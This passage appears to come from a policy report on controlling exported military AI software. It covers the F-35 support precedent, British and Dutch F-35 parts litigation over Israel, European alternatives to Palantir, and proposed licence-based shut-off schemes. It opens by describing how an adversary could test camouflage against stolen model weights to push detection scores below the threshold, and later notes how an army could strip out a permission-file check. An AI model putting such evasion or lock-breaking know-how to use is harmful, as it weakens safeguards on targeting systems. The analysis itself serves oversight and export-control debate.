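The stolen model would be far more useful for learning how to hide from it. With the weights on its own computers, the Russian army could photograph a launcher under hundreds of nets and paint patterns, run the pictures through the model and keep the patterns that bring the score below 0.9, the level at which the model marks a target. It could repeat the test as often as it liked without anyone noticing. A model that Russia built itself would be a poorer guide because its weaknesses would be partly different, although tricks that fool one model often fool others with similar training. The theft would therefore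 do harm even if Russia could build an equally good model.

The Emirates' experience also suggests that money alone is not enough to build such systems quickly. DarkMatter had a rich government as its customer and still had to hire CyberPoint's people to do the work. However, it hired them within months, and American prosecutors acted more than five years later.

The Phalcon affair suggests that delaying a rival has some value even if the rival eventually catches up. That value depends on how quickly the software becomes outdated. If enemy vehicles and camouflage change so much in a year that a targeting model needs retraining, keeping the current weights secret for a year protects most of their value. A signals library may stay useful for longer because armies replace their radios slowly, so a leak would do more lasting damage.

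Officials could test the critics' claim for each product. They could give a small, competent team three months to build a model from the best open-weight models and public pictures, then run it and the company's model on the same secret test set with the same limit on false marks. If the company's model finds 90 launchers out of 100 and the team's model finds 85, strict limits on retransfer would protect very little except knowledge of the model's weaknesses. If the team's model finds only 40, the data behind the company's model is worth guarding, and the licence should focus on the weights, the training pictures and the people who have worked with both.

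## Suspending or withdrawing software already sold

Suppose that, fourteen months after delivery, auditors find that the NATO army in the invented sale uses the recognition model to mark armed people, which its agreement forbids, and that officers approve most of those marks within seconds. The US government and the company can take away much of what keeps the software useful, although they can't take back the software itself the way the government might take back a missile.

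### Six measures, from a warning to a shut-off

| Measure | Who can order it | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | State Department, Pentagon or company | At once, if the army takes it seriously |
| Withheld updates | Company, or State for listed parts | Weeks or months |
| Withdrawn engineers | Company, or State for work on listed parts | Days |
| Suspended licence | State | The same day, for new deliveries and services |
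| Ended hosting | Whoever runs the servers, or a government with power over that firm | Hours |
| Remote shut-off | Whoever holds the switch, if the product has one | Minutes |

Every licence the State Department issues under the Arms Export Control Act must let the Secretary of State suspend, amend or revoke it without prior notice whenever the Secretary considers that advisable. If the US government is itself the seller, its contract must let it cancel or suspend the sale in unusual or compelling circumstances when the national interest requires it. Neither power, by itself, requires an allied army to delete a copy of the software it already has.

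State has no such power over the basic platform or the commercial language model in the invented sale, because it doesn't license them. The company can stop supporting them if its contract allows it. If the contract doesn't, stopping risks a claim for damages unless the government orders it. Commerce could try a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, but the legal grounds would be doubtful.

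A warning takes nothing away from the army. What the other measures leave it with depends on where the software runs.

| Measure | Army's isolated network | Seller's servers | Commercial cloud in the army's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld updates | Current version, which its staff can retrain | Current version | Current version |
| Withdrawn engineers | Software and its own trained staff | Service without expert help | Software and its own trained staff |
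| Suspended licence | Every installed copy | Only the unlisted parts | Every installed copy, if it controls the account |
| Ended hosting | Everything | Saved reports and logs | Whatever it copied in time |
| Remote shut-off | Everything, unless the software needs a renewable key | Saved reports and logs | Depends on who holds the keys |

If the software runs on an isolated network, the seller mostly has to wait for it to become outdated. The seller can suspend cloud services within hours, as Microsoft did with Israel's Unit 8200, but the customer may move its data elsewhere.

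Withholding updates can also increase the danger to civilians. If the engineers in the invented sale had left before they retrained the recognition model for snow, the army would have kept the old version, with 24 more false marks every day. The seller could keep supplying corrections and withhold only new functions, but a government that knows about unlawful strikes and keeps improving the software may be aiding those strikes. The best compromise is probably a short deadline, with corrections continuing for 30 days while the army fixes its approval procedure and all support stopping after that.

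The company could build a shut-off that works even on an isolated network. Each month the company would issue a signed permission file, which a technician would carry in on a drive along with the updates. Without a valid file, the program would stop. Few armies would accept this willingly, because the file might not arrive in wartime and an enemy might block it. A skilled administrator could also remove the check from the code. Palantir has said it cannot shut off NATO's Maven.

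### How the F-35 depends on American support

The F-35 fighter is the best precedent for withdrawing software from allies. In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. In *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, Trevithick and Rogoway (2025) found no evidence of a kill switch and concluded that Washington doesn't need one, because ending support would soon ground most of the jets.

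Operators depend on designated facilities to repair many of the aircraft's electronic boxes, which come sealed. They also depend on a cloud-based network called ALIS, which ODIN is gradually replacing, for software updates and spare parts orders. The same network loads mission data files, which describe enemy air defences and help plan a route around them. A US Air Force unit prepares these files for eleven foreign customers, who pay the full cost. American policy bars those customers from testing independently outside the continental United States. A pilot without current files could still take off, but an enemy would be more likely to detect the aircraft and shoot it down.

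An F-35 fleet that lost support would start from low readiness. Even with full support, the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026).

Targeting software on an army's own servers would last longer in one respect, because the army can buy new servers anywhere, but it would age much as the F-35's mission data does. A signals library needs new recordings as enemy radios change, just as the jet needs new files when an enemy moves its radars.

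In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that users could break its software locks and install other updates. He gave no details. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, points out that jailbreaking wouldn't supply mission data or spare parts, and could prompt Washington to stop sending both. An army that already holds an AI model's weights and has staff who can retrain them is much better placed to break a lock than an F-35 operator.

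Israel is the only F-35 customer known to have negotiated an exemption from most of this dependence. It may operate its jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad. The United States has therefore shown that it will allow at least one buyer this independence, but doing so reduces its leverage over that buyer. In 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war in Gaza.

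In 2019 Washington also expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme altogether, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey could not take delivery of jets it had already paid for, and its companies lost their places in the supply chain. It has since continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. Washington could keep the F-35s because they were still under its control, but a software seller loses that advantage once the customer has downloaded the software.

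### Why Britain kept supplying the spare parts pool

On 2 September 2024 the United Kingdom suspended export licences for items that Israeli forces might use in Gaza. The foreign secretary had found a clear risk that Israel might use them in serious violations of the law of war. The government exempted F-35 components unless it could identify them as going to Israel.

The reason is how the programme supplies parts. Britain is the second-largest supplier after the United States, and the only source of many critical parts, including ejection seats. Its companies send parts to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a shared Global Spares Pool. The US government owns the pooled spares, and Israel may draw on them as a customer.

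Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued in court that Britain could tell the pool's operators not to give British parts to Israel. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the High Court accepted a defence official's evidence that Britain couldn't do this alone, because the change needed the agreement of all eight partner nations. British officials had held informal talks with the programme's American-based office since early 2024, and the government saw no realistic prospect of persuading the other partners. The judges said this left a "blunt choice" between accepting that some parts would reach Israel and withdrawing from the programme, which would disrupt the fleets of Britain and its NATO allies.

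On 30 June 2025 the judges refused permission for a judicial review, holding that the exception was within the minister's powers and was not irrational. British law allows the minister to suspend licences but does not absolutely require it whenever there is a significant risk of serious crime. The Court of Appeal ended the challenge on 12 November by refusing permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). It held that the government, not the courts, decides whether national security outweighs the finding about Israel.

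These rulings upheld the exception under British law, as news reports often say. But the appeal judges never found it compatible with the law of war, as the campaign group GLAN notes in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*. In September 2026 the government announced new measures against trade with Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Prager (2026) reports in *UK's new Israel sanctions haven't suspended any weapons transfers* that these measures stopped no arms exports.

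In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague went further and ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts whose final destination was Israel. The Dutch government stopped direct deliveries but continued to send parts to the United States, from where they could still reach Israel. The British judges concluded that, at the time of their ruling, the Netherlands restricted indirect deliveries no more than Britain did.

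Shared software could make it easier to cut off a single country, because a hosted model can check which user is making a request, whereas nobody can design an ejection seat that stops working only in one country's aircraft. If France wanted to keep one NATO member from using a French model inside Maven, someone could probably block that member's accounts without affecting the others, but France would still need the right to demand it. A supplier that wants that right should negotiate it before joining, because afterwards every partner that depends on the system has a reason to refuse.

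### Europe's search for alternatives to Palantir

European governments had worried for years about depending on American software, and Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* reports that US limits on foreign access to advanced AI models made those worries worse. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) argue in *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads* that the continent's military data platforms depend entirely on outside suppliers because Europe lacks large technology firms and its systems are fragmented.

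France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has made one of the firmest decisions to replace software already in use. It turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and French officials long described the arrangement as temporary. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ArgonOS, a platform from the French company ChapsVision, would replace Palantir's software. Six months earlier, Palantir had announced a three-year renewal of its contract. The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* reports that the government disclosed neither the handover date nor the value of the new contract. The change will take several years, according to Ynetnews, and Palantir's software keeps running in the meantime.

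The German military has ruled out Palantir but hasn't announced a replacement. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites an unnamed person familiar with the plans who predicted that the shortlisted products could do about 80 percent of what Germany needs within a year. Germany's domestic intelligence service has chosen ChapsVision.

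Denmark signed a seven-year deal with Palantir that included Maven, and has so far only said it will look for local alternatives, according to Desmarais in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*. The Dutch government wants a full replacement within two years, and in November it was still meeting possible suppliers.

The French armed forces are testing Arcadia, a rival to Maven. The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) describes a trial during a NATO exercise in Poland in June and names Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus among the developers. France's procurement agency told Reuters that it planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and have a field-ready version by mid-2027.

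Arcadia's biggest problem may be political. In internal notes, German officials worried about swapping dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one, according to a Politico report summarised in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brussels has also refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. Germany has a domestic candidate in Helsing, whose new Clarity software runs on customers' own servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*).

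Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, said in May 2026 that as far as he knew there was "no real competitor for Palantir" (The Wald Brief, *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*). He was talking about what NATO could get quickly. He also challenged European companies to prove they could deliver working systems fast (The European Conservative, *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*). The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reported in July that Polish security services were looking at homegrown tools, and by November several European companies had products to show, but Poland still bought Maven for its armed forces that month.

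### Leverage and the fear of dependence

An audit can reveal misuse, but it can't stop an army that doesn't care about the result. The threat of losing the software gives that army some reason to act on the auditors' findings, which makes it the seller's strongest check on misuse. It also worries buyers that have done nothing wrong, because the seller could use it in a quarrel over trade or territory. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) reports that Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might consider cancelling its F-35 contract if Washington restricted those jets as it had Ukraine's F-16s.

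A buyer that leaves its supplier may face fewer checks. If it builds its own software, no foreign government can set conditions. If it buys from another European country, officials there probably won't inspect anything after delivery. An army that wanted to avoid scrutiny would find either option attractive.

Avoiding scrutiny doesn't seem to be the main motive in Europe, however. German officers objected to outsiders in their database, and Dutch ministers want to operate independently. None of the governments trying to replace Palantir has publicly complained that Washington checks their targeting too closely. Sellers may therefore be able to keep strict conditions on misuse if they can convince buyers that they won't cut off the software for other reasons.

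Oren (2026) reports in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called Europe's turn away from American technology reckless. Karp has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is an independent argument on the same side. Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst at the British think tank RUSI, wrote in 2025 that for a country relying on American satellites, communications, targeting and munitions, dependence on F-35 software "isn't your main problem". Much the same applies to a headquarters that runs French software on American intelligence. Still, software is a sensible place to start for a government that wants to reduce its dependence. Bronk thinks Britain would need a decade to build a credible force without the F-35, while Germany hopes to have most of a targeting platform within a year.

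### Agreed grounds and shared control

The seller and buyer could write the grounds for suspension into the terms of sale. For the recognition model, these might be using it to mark people, passing the weights to another country and refusing an audit. The army would get 14 days to answer an accusation and 30 more to correct the problem, during which the company would supply corrections but no new functions. The seller's government would promise not to suspend support over unrelated disputes.

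That promise could not fully bind the US government, because American law lets it suspend any licence. Breaking the promise would still hurt the United States, since every other customer would notice. Clear grounds for suspension would also help the seller, because officials could act on an agreed breach without first arguing about what "misuse" means.

Even when the seller and buyer have agreed on the grounds for suspension, someone has to decide whether a breach has happened. The permission file could require signatures from two of three parties: the seller's government, the buyer and a third NATO member. The seller could then shut down the software over the buyer's objection only if the third country agreed. If each file lasted 90 days and the seller and the third country both refused to renew it, the software would stop after 45 days on average. A shorter period would stop misuse sooner,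 but would also make the buyer's army more vulnerable if a new file failed to arrive in wartime.

This reverses the default in the F-35 programme, where partners keep receiving parts unless all of them agree to a change, so any one of them can block a suspension. With the permission file, the software stops unless two parties agree to keep it running. The third country might still sign every time to avoid offending an ally, especially if it used the same software itself.

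The army could also break the lock by altering the program so that it no longer checks for the file. Auditors would probably notice, because the program's fingerprint would change, but they couldn't switch the model off. The arrangement suits the signals module better than the recognition model. An army can retrain a vehicle detector on its own drone pictures, but if it broke the lock on the signals module, it would lose the seller's new radio recordings, and the module's library would slowly go out of date.
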